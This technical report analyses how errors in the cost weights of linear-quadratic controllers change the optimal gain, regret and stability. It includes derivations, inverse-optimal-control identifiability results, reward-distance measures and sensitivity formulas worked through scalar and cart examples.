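# Robustness of Optimal Control Policies to Errors in the Cost Function: Sensitivity Bounds and What They Imply for Learned Controllers

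## The linear-quadratic controller and its cost

Optimal control is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to steer a changing system at the lowest cost. In its best-understood problem, the system is linear, random noise disturbs it, and the cost is quadratic. The solution is a fixed matrix that turns the system's current state into a control input. Engineers use these controllers to keep an aircraft at its altitude or a chemical reactor at its temperature. The controller is optimal for the cost used to compute it. If the designer specifies the wrong cost, the harm depends on how the control law is computed from that cost.

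### The system and the objective

At each time step t the system has a state x(t), a list of numbers such as positions, speeds or temperatures. The controller applies an input u(t), noise w(t) disturbs the outcome, and the next state is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

The matrix A describes how the state evolves without any input, and B describes how inputs affect it. The noise w(t) is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance W, and it is independent across time steps. For now, the controller observes x(t) when it sets u(t), but it never observes w(t).

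Every step incurs a stage cost

x(t)'Q x(t) + u(t)'R u(t),

where the prime marks a transpose. Q sets the price of deviations from zero, which stands for the desired operating point, and R sets the price of control effort. Q has to be positive semidefinite, so that no state earns a negative cost, although some states may be free. R has to be positive definite, so that every input other than zero costs something.

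Because the noise never stops, these costs add up to infinity over an endless run, so one of two finite objectives is usually used instead. The average-cost objective is the long-run expected cost per step, which does not depend on the starting state. The discounted objective sums the costs after multiplying the cost at time t by β^t, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. Yüksel (2026), in *Optimization and Control of Stochastic Systems*, gives two reasons for discounting: uncertainty about the future makes people more cautious about optimising for distant stages, and in economics a good today may be worth more than the same good later. The average cost is the default in what follows.

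### Deriving the gain

Dynamic programming solves the problem backwards from the final step. At each step, the best input minimises the present stage cost plus the expected cost-to-go from the next state, where the cost-to-go is the expected cost from that state onwards under optimal control. Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control* (2009) applies this method over a finite number of steps. The final cost is quadratic and each backward step keeps it quadratic, so the cost-to-go has the form x'Px plus a constant at every step. As the horizon grows, P converges to a fixed matrix, which can be found by solving the equation for a single step.

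From state x, an input u leads to the state Ax + Bu + w. Its expected cost-to-go, leaving out the constant, is

E (Ax + Bu + w)'P(Ax + Bu + w) = (Ax + Bu)'P(Ax + Bu) + tr(PW).

The cross terms vanish because the noise has mean zero, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The quantity to minimise over u is therefore

x'Qx + u'Ru + (Ax + Bu)'P(Ax + Bu) + tr(PW).

Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2(R + B'PB)u + 2B'PAx = 0. Since R is positive definite, R + B'PB has an inverse and the solution is a minimum. The optimal input is u = Kx, with the gain

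K = -(R + B'PB)^(-1) B'PA.

Now put this input back into the expression. The quadratic part has to equal x'Px once more, because P has settled, and that requirement is the algebraic Riccati equation:

P = Q + A'PA - A'PB (R + B'PB)^(-1) B'PA.

The leftover constant, tr(PW), is what each further step adds to the bill, so it is the optimal average cost.

Q affects the gain K only through P, while R affects it both through P and directly, inside the inverse. W appears in neither formula. Stanford University describes the policy as "strangely" independent of W, since the controller for a very noisy system is the same as the controller for a system with no noise, and only the cost differs. This part of the theory doesn't need the Gaussian assumption either. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) assumes only that the noise is independent and has mean zero.

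The noise does change the value of feedback. In a simulation from the Stanford notes, with five states, two inputs and 30 steps, the optimal feedback law has an average cost of 224.2. Fixing all inputs in advance from the starting state gives a cost of 423.7, only slightly better than the 442.0 from applying no control. A controller that knew every disturbance in advance would reach 137.6, but no real controller has that knowledge. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from reacting to the state at each step, and K determines that reaction. An error in the cost function worsens performance by changing K.

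The derivation assumed that P exists and that the resulting loop is stable. Under the controller, the state follows x(t+1) = L x(t) + w(t), where L = A + BK is the closed-loop matrix, and the loop is stable when every eigenvalue of L is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Yüksel gives sufficient conditions. The system must be stabilisable, meaning that some gain makes it stable, and detectable through the cost, meaning that every mode that does not die out by itself shows up in x'Qx. Without noise, the total cost under the optimal gain is finite, so the inputs must shrink to zero because R penalises them, and x'Qx must shrink to zero as well. Under detectability, x'Qx can only shrink to zero in this way if the state does too.

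The second condition concerns the cost. Consider a system with a single state, A = 1 and Q = 0. The optimal policy is never to apply any control, which has zero cost, even though noise drives the state further and further away. This happens because Q does not penalize the drift. If the weights used to evaluate the controller are positive definite, however, a fixed linear gain has a finite average cost exactly when its closed loop is stable, as Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) note in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*.

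### A scalar example

One small case can carry most of the theory. Set A = B = Q = R = 1 and give the noise variance 1. The system is a random walk that the controller can push, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and a unit of squared deviation costs as much as a unit of squared effort. The Riccati equation becomes

P = 1 + P - P²/(1 + P),

which simplifies to P² = P + 1. Its positive root is the golden ratio, P = 1.618. The gain is K = -P/(1 + P) = -0.618, the closed-loop "matrix" is L = 1 - 0.618 = 0.382, and the optimal average cost is P times the noise variance, again 1.618. The backward recursion gets there quickly. Starting from P = 0 it runs through 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, and the fifth step gives 1.618.

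At each step the controller removes about 62% of the deviation and leaves 38%. The variance of the state settles at 1/(1 - 0.382²) = 1.171. Average squared effort is 0.618² times that, or 0.447, and the two add up to 1.618, the cost given by the Riccati equation. Setting K = -1 would cancel the whole deviation at each step and reduce the variance to 1, but average squared effort would rise to 1, for a total cost of 2. With K = 0 the variance grows without limit.

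The discount factor β is part of the cost, just as Q and R are. The discounted controller comes from multiplying both A and B by the square root of β and solving the same equations. In the example, β = 0.9 slightly weakens the gain, from -0.618 to -0.588. But discounting also weakens the stability guarantee that comes with optimality. *Optimal controller/observer gains of discounted-cost LQG systems* (Bijl and Schön, 2019) treats the continuous-time problem, in which an exponent α replaces the discount factor and the closed-loop eigenvalues are guaranteed to lie below -α. A genuine discount means a negative α, so the guarantee allows the state to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the discount shrinks its cost.

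In discrete time, a controller that is optimal for a discounted cost can let the state diverge even with ordinary numbers. Take A = 1.1, B = R = 1, a small state weight Q = 0.01 and β = 0.8. The optimal discounted gain is about -0.08, so L is about 1.02 and the state diverges. Anyone who takes over a controller designed for a discounted cost should compute L first.

### When the state is hidden

Often the controller has only noisy and partial measurements,

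y(t) = C x(t) + v(t),

where C describes what the sensors pick up and the measurement noise v(t) is Gaussian with covariance V. This is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, LQG for short. The version with an observed state is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

The standard solution adds a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate x̂(t) of the state. Each step has two parts. The filter first predicts the next state from the model, as A x̂(t) + B u(t). When the new measurement arrives, it corrects the prediction in proportion to the surprise, the gap between what the sensors read and what they should have read:

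x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + G [ y(t+1) - C(A x̂(t) + B u(t)) ].

The filter gain G sets how far to trust the sensors over the model. In the long run it is

G = S C'(C S C' + V)^(-1),

where S is the covariance of the prediction error and solves a second Riccati equation,

S = A S A' + W - A S C'(C S C' + V)^(-1) C S A'.

W and V take the places in the filter's Riccati equation that Q and R have in the controller's. The optimal policy is u(t) = K x̂(t), with the same K as in the fully observed problem, so the controller uses the estimate as if it were the state. This is the separation principle. Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) states that K does not depend on C, W or V, and that the filter gains do not depend on B, Q or R.

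Yüksel shows why the controller gains nothing by steering to get better measurements. The controller knows its past inputs and can subtract their effect from the measurements, which leaves the problem of estimating an uncontrolled system. The estimation error is therefore the same under every policy. The expected state cost is the sum of the cost of the estimate, E x̂'Qx̂, and the cost of the estimation error, and the policy can influence only the first. Since x̂ follows a linear system with known state and its own noise, minimizing the remaining cost is an ordinary LQR problem, whose optimal gain does not depend on the noise.

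The argument fails if the controller does not know which inputs took effect. In Yüksel's example, a control signal is sent over a channel that sometimes loses it, and the sender is not notified of the loss. Inputs then alter the quality of later estimates, and a designer can no longer rely on the split between estimation and control.

In the standard problem, an error in Q or R changes K but not the filter. If we add a sensor with C = 1 and measurement noise of variance 1 to the scalar example, the equation for S becomes S² = S + 1. Its positive solution is again the golden ratio, and the filter gain is G = 0.618. If the designer then doubles Q by mistake, the control gain changes from -0.618 to -0.732, while G stays at 0.618.

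The cost weights still determine how much estimation errors add to the cost. With the correct Q, the hidden state raises the optimal average cost in the example from 1.618 to 2.236, and part of that increase is the squared estimation error weighted by Q. So a designer with the wrong Q will build the right filter but may misjudge how much a better sensor would reduce the cost.

Discounting complicates this a little. Bijl and Schön jointly optimized the controller and a fixed-gain observer and found that separation holds "in an adjusted form". Their observer gain depends on the discount exponent and the uncertainty about the initial state, but not on Q or R. The same gain applies to the early steps, when the estimate is poor, and to the later ones, and the discount determines how much the early steps count. So with this type of observer, a wrong discount rate, unlike a wrong Q, changes the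 estimator as well as the controller.

The literature uses the names "LQR" and "LQG" inconsistently. Mania and colleagues use "LQR" when the state is observed and "LQG" when it is hidden, as does this report. Others use "LQG" whenever a linear system has Gaussian noise. UC Berkeley's *Discrete Time Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Optimal Control* (2016) lists "state feedback" and "output feedback" versions, and Todorov (2014) derives "LQG" gains for a system whose state the controller knows. A robustness result for "LQG" may therefore concern a loop with no filter, so it is worth checking for a measurement equation before relying on the result.

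### Where a wrong cost comes from

The design cost is the cost function used to compute the controller, and the true cost is the one by which the controller should be judged. They differ most often because an engineer tunes the weights by hand, choosing Q and R, simulating the response, and adjusting them repeatedly until it looks acceptable. The final values reflect what looked acceptable in simulation and are not claimed to be measurements.

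In other cases an analyst fits the cost to data, for instance by regressing energy bills or comfort ratings on states and inputs. The weights then contain sampling error and any distortion from fitting a quadratic to a cost that is not quadratic. An analyst can also infer the cost from behaviour, by watching a skilled operator and looking for weights under which the operator's actions would be optimal. Behaviour cannot fully determine the weights because, as Mania and colleagues point out, scaling Q and R by the same factor leaves the optimal gain unchanged. In the scalar example, an operator with K = -0.618 may have Q = R = 1 in mind, or Q = R = 10.

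Finally, the signal that reports the cost may be corrupt. A meter drifts, a rater misunderstands the scale, or someone tampers with the record.

Far more work exists on errors in the model than on errors in the cost. Mania and colleagues take Q and R as known and study what happens when a designer estimates A and B and treats the estimates as exact. They first bound the change in P, then use that to bound the loss of performance. Since Q and R enter the same Riccati equation, the same approach can be used for errors in the cost. Cost errors are harder to detect in practice, though. An engineer can catch a wrong A by comparing predicted states with observed ones, but Q plays no part in predicting the state. With a wrong Q, the loop can run for years as designed and perform very well on the design cost, and no amount of data on states and inputs will reveal the error.

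Anyone judging such a controller needs to know how far K is from the gain that the true cost would have produced, how much regret results, and whether the loop is still stable. Regret is the true cost of the controller in use minus the true cost of the best one. The size of the change in K does not by itself determine the regret or the stability. Near the optimum, a noticeable change in K may add almost no regret, while in a loop whose L is already close to 1, slightly weakening the gain can make the loop unstable.

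## Which errors in the cost matter, and how to measure them

The size of an error in the design cost indicates little about its effect on the controller unless we also know what kind of error it is. A design cost far from the true cost can still give the right gain, and one very close to it can give a gain that lets the state drift away.

### Changes that leave the policy alone

The simplest harmless error is to scale Q and R by the same factor, because P then scales by that factor too, and the factor cancels in the formula for K. Adding a constant to every stage cost is also harmless, because it raises the average cost of every policy by the same amount.

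Another harmless change is harder to spot. Choose any symmetric matrix S and add to the stage cost

x(t)'S x(t) - x(t+1)'S x(t+1).

Over T steps, each term in this sum cancels part of the one before, leaving only x(0)'Sx(0) - x(T)'Sx(T). Under a stable policy the expected remainder stays bounded, so its average per step goes to zero as T grows, and the policy's average cost doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from a reward signal, researchers call this potential shaping, with x'Sx as the potential. If the objective is discounted, β multiplies the second term of each step's difference.

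The weights can change a great deal. If we substitute Ax + Bu + w for x(t+1) and take the expectation over the noise, the state weight becomes Q + S - A'SA and the control weight becomes R - B'SB. The cost also gains a cross term, -2x'A'SBu, and a constant, -tr(SW). The cost-to-go matrix becomes P + S.

In the scalar example, S = 0.5 turns the stage cost x² + u² into

x² - xu + 0.5u² - 0.5.

R has fallen to 0.5, and P has risen from 1.618 to 2.118. When the cost contains a cross term 2x'Nu, the gain is K = -(R + B'PB)^(-1)(B'PA + N'). Here N = -0.5, so K = -(2.118 - 0.5)/(0.5 + 2.118) = -0.618, the same as before. The average cost is also unchanged, at 2.118 - 0.5 = 1.618. But if an analyst drops the cross term, the remaining Q = 1 and R = 0.5 give K = -0.732, the same wrong gain as doubling Q in the original cost.

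The equivalence holds only for stable policies. In the example, once S exceeds 0.618, some combinations of state and control have a negative quadratic cost, and a policy that makes the state grow without bound can drive the total cost to minus infinity. The equivalence also depends on the system. If A changes from 1 to 1.2, the original cost gives K = -0.794 and the transformed one gives -0.836, so an error in the cost that is harmless on one system may change the optimal policy on another.

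Setting S = -P shows what remains of a cost once telescoping terms are out of the way. The cost-to-go matrix is then zero, and apart from a constant the stage cost collapses to

(u - Kx)'M(u - Kx), with M = R + B'PB.

In the example this is 2.618(u + 0.618x)². So over stable policies, any quadratic cost amounts to a penalty for deviating from its own optimal policy. An error in the cost matters only if it changes K or changes M by more than a scale factor.

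With one input, M is a single number and scaling absorbs it, so two costs with the same K rank all stable policies identically. With several inputs, they may rank them differently. For example, in a system made of two separate copies of the scalar system, multiplying the second copy's cost by five leaves both gains at -0.618. But it can reverse the ranking of a controller that performs poorly in the first copy and one that performs poorly in the second.

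### Kalman's inverse problem

In 1964 Rudolf Kalman reversed the usual design problem by asking whether a given gain is optimal for some cost. Anyone who infers a cost from an operator's behaviour assumes that such a cost exists.

The scalar example can be solved by hand. Fix R = 1 and write K = -k. The gain formula gives P = k/(1 - k), and the Riccati equation then gives

Q = k²/(1 - k).

At k = 0.618, Q is 1, as it should be. Q grows without limit as k approaches 1 and is negative for k above 1. Gains between -2 and 0 stabilise the system, but only those between -1 and 0 are optimal for some admissible cost without cross terms.

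The gain K = -1.5 is stabilising but never optimal. It pushes the state past zero, leaving L = -0.5, while K = -0.5 leaves L = 0.5. Both gains give the state a variance of 1.333, but average squared effort is 3 with K = -1.5 and 0.333 with K = -0.5. K = -0.5 therefore has a lower cost for any positive weights on deviation and effort.

Allowing cross terms changes the answer, because every stabilising gain is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For example, the cost (u + 1.5x)² is never negative, and u = -1.5x brings it to zero. Knowing that a stabilising gain is optimal for some quadratic cost therefore gives no information about its value.

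A small error in the observed gain can also cause a large error in the inferred cost. The formula for Q gives Q = 18 for a gain of -0.95 and Q = 98 for a gain of -0.99, so a 4% error in the gain can inflate the inferred weight fivefold. The operator may also not be optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. They ask whether a slight error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. This can happen in the scalar case. If an operator habitually overshoots with K = -1.5, a fit restricted to Q and R moves towards K = -1, and the analyst concludes that the operator gives almost no weight to effort.

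The continuous-time version of the example, in which the input sets the state's rate of change, is less restrictive. Its optimal gain is -√(Q/R), so every stabilising gain is optimal for some cost. Iracleous and Alexandridis warn that optimality conditions for continuous time do not carry over directly to discrete time, and an early letter, *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems*, discusses the differences for single-input systems. A result from Kalman's paper therefore needs to be checked for discrete time before it is applied to a sampled controller.

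*Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* (Huang and Zhu, 2022) gives a frequency-domain test for systems with several states and inputs, based on work by Sugimoto and Yamamoto. The test assumes that the inputs can steer every state, A is invertible, no input is redundant and K stabilises the loop. Under these assumptions, K is optimal for some Q and R exactly when some positive definite R meets three conditions.

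The first condition is that M = R + B'PB must be positive definite. K and R already determine M as R(I + KA^(-1)B)^(-1). In the scalar example with R = 1, M equals 1/(1 + K), which is -2 at K = -1.5, so that gain fails the condition.

The second compares the loop with R at every frequency. It measures how the loop alters a signal injected at the plant's input. This response, squared and weighted by M, must be at least R. The state cost has to account for any difference, so a shortfall at some frequency would require a negative state cost there.

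The last condition is a form of detectability for the implied Q. The theorem's definition of the weighting matrix has A where the closed-loop matrix L belongs, apparently a misprint. With R = 1, the definition as printed rules out even K = -0.618.

In practice a numerical search is easier. Once K is fixed, the Riccati equation and the gain formula are linear in P, Q and R, so Huang and Zhu pose the search for a suitable cost as a convex problem. A solver either finds one or shows that none exists. They use the search as an attacker would, to find the smallest falsification of the cost that would make a learner adopt a harmful gain. The same search works equally well for checking a gain of unknown origin.

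### How many costs fit one gain

A gain that is optimal for one cost is usually optimal for many, even after fixing the scale and ruling out cross terms. In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fix the scale by requiring the diagonal entries of R to add up to 1. They then use a counting argument: a linear policy with n states and m inputs has mn entries, so it can determine at most mn cost parameters. With four states and one input, the gain has four entries while Q alone has ten free weights, so at least six dimensions of the cost remain undetermined however much data the analyst collects.

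Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, characterise this ambiguity exactly when R is the identity matrix. Two different Q give the same gain when they differ by a telescoping term with SB = 0, which leaves R alone and creates no cross term. Their example has two states, which can be read as a velocity v and a position p. The input pushes the velocity, and the velocity then adds to the position. The true cost charges for position only, p² + u². For any α between 0 and 1, the cost

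αv² + 2αvp + p² + u²

gives the same gain. The extra terms are α times the squared position one step later minus α times the squared position now, and since a push takes two steps to reach the position, the present input has no effect on them. At α = 0.9 the matrix of extra terms has a Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) of 1.56. The norm of the original Q is 1.

Nothing in the two operators' behaviour shows that one dislikes speed and the other is indifferent to it, though an analyst who reads these weights as preferences will conclude this. Yet Zhang and Ringh prove that their estimator converges to the true gain even where the cost remains ambiguous.

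More informative data can reduce the ambiguity. Over a finite number of steps, the telescoping sum leaves a term at the final time, which changes the last few gains unless the final cost changes to match. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) shows that, with R equal to the identity and under some regularity conditions, the full sequence of time-varying closed-loop matrices determines Q uniquely. In continuous time, *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) derives an index from the problem data and proves that the normalised cost is unique if the index is positive, and only if it is positive when the true Q is positive definite.

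Even over a finite horizon, behaviour may not determine Q uniquely. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) notes that this can happen when the inputs cannot steer every part of the state. A penalty on a mode that no input can reach adds the same cost under every policy, so it does not affect behaviour.

The variety of the data matters more than the amount. Jin and colleagues prove that, when the cost has no linear terms, a new observation adds nothing if its state is a linear combination of states already seen, because every cost that fits the earlier actions also predicts the new one. For a state outside the span of those already seen, the error in the predicted action grows at most in proportion to the state's distance from that span.

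They also tested how well the inferred cost predicts the expert's actions when the planning horizon changes. Their simulated expert has two state variables, plans 10 steps ahead and applies only the first action of each plan. From eight exact observations, they inferred a Q that was off by 0.24 in Frobenius norm. They then shortened the horizon to 4 steps and predicted the expert's actions at 1,000 new states. Predictions from the inferred cost had a mean error of 0.16, compared with 0.70 for a gain fitted directly to the actions. With a 2-step horizon, the errors were 0.38 and 1.86.

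The inferred cost carried over better than the copied policy in one small simulation, but the errors of 0.16 and 0.38 matter as much. At the original horizon, exact data of this kind would have allowed perfect prediction at every state. Q has three unknown weights and the gain has only two entries, so the gain does not determine Q uniquely. This ambiguity caused errors only when the horizon changed.

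### Sizing an error

If both costs are known, or someone claims a bound on their difference, there are several ways to express that difference as one number. The table compares four design costs with the true cost x² + u² in the scalar example, leaving out constants.

The matrix norm is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two weight matrices, including cross terms. The relative error is the largest percentage error in the stage cost over all states and controls, after rescaling the design cost to make this error as small as possible. The logged-data error is the average error divided by the average true cost, on data recorded while the controller ran with K = -0.618. The correlation distance is √(1 - ρ)/√2, where ρ is the correlation between the two stage costs when x and u are independent standard normal variables.

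| Design cost | Optimal gain | Matrix norm | Relative error | Logged-data error | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x² + 10u² | -0.618 | 12.7 | 0% | 900% | 0 |
| x² - xu + 0.5u² | -0.618 | 0.87 | 75% | 31% | 0.31 |
| 2x² + u² | -0.732 | 1.00 | 33% | 72% | 0.16 |
| 3.618u² | 0 (state drifts) | 2.80 | 100% | 0% | 0.38 |

The first two costs are harmless, the third does some damage and the last is disastrous, but none of the columns lists them in that order of severity, because in each one at least one of the harmless costs scores worse than the doubled Q.

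**Matrix norm.** Most perturbation bounds use this measure because it fits the algebra of the Riccati equation. It counts a change of scale as an error, so costs should be normalised first. Dividing by R isn't enough, because the telescoping part has to be removed beforehand. If it isn't, dividing the second cost in the table by its R gives 2x² - 2xu + u², in which the state weight looks doubled.

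The norm also depends on units, since measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres divides its weight by 10,000. It also treats directions with small and large weights alike. For example, a system might consist of two separate copies of the scalar system, with state weights of 1 and 0.01. Changing either weight by 0.01 gives an error of norm 0.01. Raising the first weight by that amount only moves its gain from -0.618 to -0.620, but lowering the second by that amount removes the only reason to control that state, and its average cost under the original weight becomes infinite.

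**Relative error** tells the two cases apart, at about 0.5% and 100%. It does not depend on units, and for quadratic costs it can be computed from eigenvalues. A bound that holds at every state and control also holds for the average cost of every policy, which makes a regret bound possible. However, relative error can be large even when the error is harmless. It is 75% for the harmless telescoped cost, but only 33% for the harmful doubling of Q. In Zhang and Ringh's example it reaches 100%, because the true cost of velocity is zero and no positive weight is close to zero in relative terms. A small relative error is therefore reassuring, but a large one does not show that the error is harmful. Relative error is also hard to establish from data, which never cover every state and control.

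**Average error on a dataset** is the easiest measure to obtain and, I think, the least safe to rely on alone. The table shows an error of exactly zero for a cost that switches the controller off. Data logged under the fixed gain u = -0.618x determine only the sum Q + 0.382R, so any weights with the right sum fit perfectly, including Q = 0 and R = 3.618.

An adversary can exploit the same weakness. Huang and Zhu falsified the recorded costs in a simulated vehicle's training data by 2.296%, and the resulting policy steered the vehicle into a dangerous position. The falsified costs still fit a quadratic exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the attack.

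**Distances between reward functions.** Skalse and Abate object to plain Euclidean distance because it can put very different reward functions close together and equivalent ones far apart, as seen here. The usual remedy is to convert each reward function to a standard form that removes potential shaping, then compare the standard forms in a way that ignores scale. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance, which uses the correlation distance for the comparison. The conversion is needed because correlation alone puts the telescoped cost further from the true cost than the doubled Q, as the table's last column shows.

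*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) uses a model of the system's transitions to compute the standard form. *STARC* (2023) also removes changes that shift reward between possible next states without altering its expected value. Replacing x(t+1)'Sx(t+1) with its expectation, the step used earlier to find the new weights, is one such change. EPIC does not remove this change, so it may assign a positive distance to two costs that rank all policies the same way.

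Standard forms remove only the errors they were designed to remove. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to shaped rewards. As the noise increased, the advantage of standardised distances over direct comparison shrank until the two performed about equally well.

For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the form (u - Kx)'M(u - Kx) gives an exact version of this comparison. The method is to solve one Riccati equation for each of the two costs, then compare the gains K and, after rescaling, the matrices M. In the table, the first two costs show no difference, and the others change the gain. The comparison requires A and B and holds only for the system they describe.

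## Computing how far the optimal gain moves for a small error

That comparison needs both costs, but the designer usually doesn't know the true cost and has only a list of weights that might be off by 10% or so. The derivatives of P and K with respect to the weights show which weights are worth checking. They also show why the same 10% error can matter a good deal in one loop and hardly at all in another.

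### Deriving the formulas

Under the optimal gain, the cost-to-go from state x is the present stage cost plus the cost-to-go from the next state, which is Lx when there is no noise. This gives the Riccati equation in its closed-loop form:

P = Q + K'RK + L'PL.

Now change Q by a small matrix dQ and R by a small matrix dR. P and K change too, and since L = A + BK, L changes by B dK. Keeping only first-order terms gives

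dP = dQ + K'dR K + L'dP L + dK'(RK + B'PL) + (RK + B'PL)'dK.

The bracket is zero. Substituting L = A + BK turns it into (R + B'PB)K + B'PA, and the gain formula sets exactly that to zero. What remains is

dP = L'dP L + dQ + K'dR K.

The change in the gain drops out because K already minimises the cost. By the earlier formula (u - Kx)'M(u - Kx), with M = R + B'PB, moving K by dK for one step adds x'dK'M dK x to the cost, which is second order in dK. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) omits the gain change from its sensitivity bound for the same reason. In the scalar example M is 2.618, so moving the gain by 0.01 for one step adds only 0.00026x².

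An equation of this type is called a discrete Lyapunov equation. It is linear in dP, and its solution is a sum over future steps:

dP = E + L'E L + (L')²E L² + ..., with E = dQ + K'dR K.

Here E is the error in the stage cost under the controller's current gain, so x'dP x is the sum of that error along the controller's noise-free path from x.

For the gain itself, write the optimality condition as RK + B'PL = 0 and differentiate it. The terms are dR K + R dK + B'dP L + B'PB dK = 0, and solving for dK gives

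dK = -(R + B'PB)^(-1)(dR K + B'dP L).

The first term in the last bracket is the change in the cost of the present input. The second is the change in the cost of the state that input leads to. An error in Q changes only the second term, while an error in R changes both.

Testing the code with a 1% rise in both weights catches most mistakes. dP must then be 1% of P, which makes the last bracket 1% of RK + B'PL. That sum is zero, so the gain doesn't move, as scale invariance requires.

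Kao and Hennequin's *Automatic differentiation of Sylvester, Lyapunov, and algebraic Riccati equations* (2020) gives an equation for dP that also includes terms for errors in A and B. *Influence Functions for Data Attribution in Linear System Identification and LQR Control* (2025) derives the same Lyapunov equation for errors in the dynamics alone. Only the matrix E differs between the two kinds of error, so a designer can compare them with the same software. In the scalar example, a 1% error in A moves the gain about five times as far as a 1% error in Q.

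With n states, the Lyapunov equation is a set of n(n+1)/2 linear equations that must be solved once for each uncertain weight. Kao and Hennequin also work backwards from a single output, so that one Lyapunov equation gives that output's derivatives with respect to all the weights. If the output is the optimal average cost tr(PW), the solution of that equation is the covariance of the state, and the derivative with respect to a state weight is the average square of that state under the optimal controller.

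In continuous time, *An Algebraic Method for Optimizing the State, Control, and Terminal State Weight* (2026) obtains the derivative of P from the corresponding Lyapunov equation and uses such derivatives to tune the weights without numerical integration.

*DiffTune-MPC* (2023) covers controllers that plan over a finite horizon and replan at every step. To find how the first planned input depends on one entry of Q, it solves an auxiliary LQR problem with the same dynamics and quadratic weights. That problem starts from a zero state and, at the step where the weight changes, has a linear cost proportional to the planned deviation at that step. If that deviation is zero, changing the weight has no first-order effect on the input.

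### Checking the scalar example

In the scalar example, L = 0.382, so dP/dQ = 1/(1 - 0.382²) = 1.171, which is the state variance computed earlier, and dP/dR = 0.618² × 1.171 = 0.447, which is the average squared effort.

For the gain,

dK/dQ = -(1.171 × 0.382)/2.618 = -0.171,

dK/dR = -(-0.618 + 0.447 × 0.382)/2.618 = +0.171.

The two derivatives are equal and opposite because Q and R are both 1, so raising them by the same amount does not change K. Their signs are as expected, since a larger weight on deviations strengthens the control and a larger weight on effort weakens it.

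The exact gain is easy to compute for any Q, so we can see how far the straight-line prediction holds.

| Change in Q | Predicted change in K | Actual change in K |
|---|---|---|
| -50% | +0.0854 | +0.1180 |
| -10% | +0.0171 | +0.0180 |
| +10% | -0.0171 | -0.0162 |
| +100% | -0.1708 | -0.1140 |

The prediction is about 5% off for a 10% error, which is good enough for deciding what to check, but it is off by half for a doubled weight. The formula also understates the change when Q is too low, which is the error that weakens the control. A guarantee for an error of a given size requires other tools, such as those in *A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations* (2026).

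Percentages are often easier to judge. With A = B = R = 1 and K = -k, a 1% error in Q changes the gain by (1 - k)/(2 - k) percent. This is 0.28% at k = 0.618 and never reaches 0.5%, so the gain on this system is fairly insensitive to errors in the cost. The reciprocal applies when inferring a cost from behaviour, so at k = 0.95 a 1% error in the observed gain becomes a 21% error in the inferred Q.

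### Why the answer grows near instability

The factor 1/(1 - L²) is 1.17 at L = 0.382, 5.3 at L = 0.9 and 50 at L = 0.99. When a deviation persists for longer, the error in the cost function applies at more time steps, and these errors accumulate in P.

For several states, *Perturbation Analysis of the Discrete Riccati Equation* (Konstantinov, Petkov and Christov, 1993) expresses this through the Lyapunov operator, which maps a matrix Z to Z - L'ZL. Its eigenvalues are 1 - λiλj for each pair of eigenvalues λi, λj of L. When the loop is stable, none is zero, so dP exists and is unique. But if the magnitude of an eigenvalue of L approaches 1, the limit of stability, some 1 - λiλj approaches zero, and solving for dP requires dividing by it.

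A small Q can produce this. Lowering Q from 1 to 0.01 in the scalar example changes the gain to -0.095 and L to 0.905. The derivative dK/dQ is then -4.5, about 26 times as large as before. The relative sensitivity grows much less, and a 1% error in Q still moves the gain by less than 0.5%. But an error of fixed size is now dangerous, as in the earlier example with a state weight of 0.01.

A small weight doesn't always have this effect. If A is 1.2 instead of 1, the system is unstable without control, so the optimal gain has to stabilize it however small the weight is. With Q = 0.01, the gain is -0.384 and L is 0.816, and a 1% error in Q moves the gain by only 0.04%. The gain is more sensitive for modes that neither decay nor grow quickly without control, because the cost alone then determines it.

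### A cart with position and velocity

With two states, an error in one weight can show up in an unexpected entry of the gain. Consider a cart with position p and velocity v, as in the earlier example from Zhang and Ringh. Apart from noise,

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t), v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t).

Let the stage cost be p² + 2v² + u². With the states in the order position, velocity, the solution is

P = [3.236, 2.618; 2.618, 5.854], K = [-0.382, -1.236], L = [1, 1; -0.382, -0.236],

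where semicolons separate the rows. Since B = [0; 1], M is a single number, 1 + 5.854 = 6.854.

Suppose the velocity weight is slightly wrong. Per unit of error, dQ has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. The Lyapunov equation is then three linear equations for the three distinct entries of dP, and its solution is

dP = [0.268, 0.234; 0.234, 1.226].

Multiplying by B' picks out the second row, [0.234, 1.226]. Multiplying that by L gives [-0.234, -0.055], and dividing by -6.854 gives dK = [0.034, 0.008]. The same steps for the other weights give the following changes, with the exact values in brackets.

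| Weight raised by 10% | Change in the position entry of K | Change in the velocity entry of K |
|---|---|---|
| Position | -0.0140 (-0.0135) | -0.0179 (-0.0172) |
| Velocity | +0.0068 (+0.0066) | +0.0016 (+0.0016) |
| Control effort | +0.0071 (+0.0069) | +0.0163 (+0.0157) |

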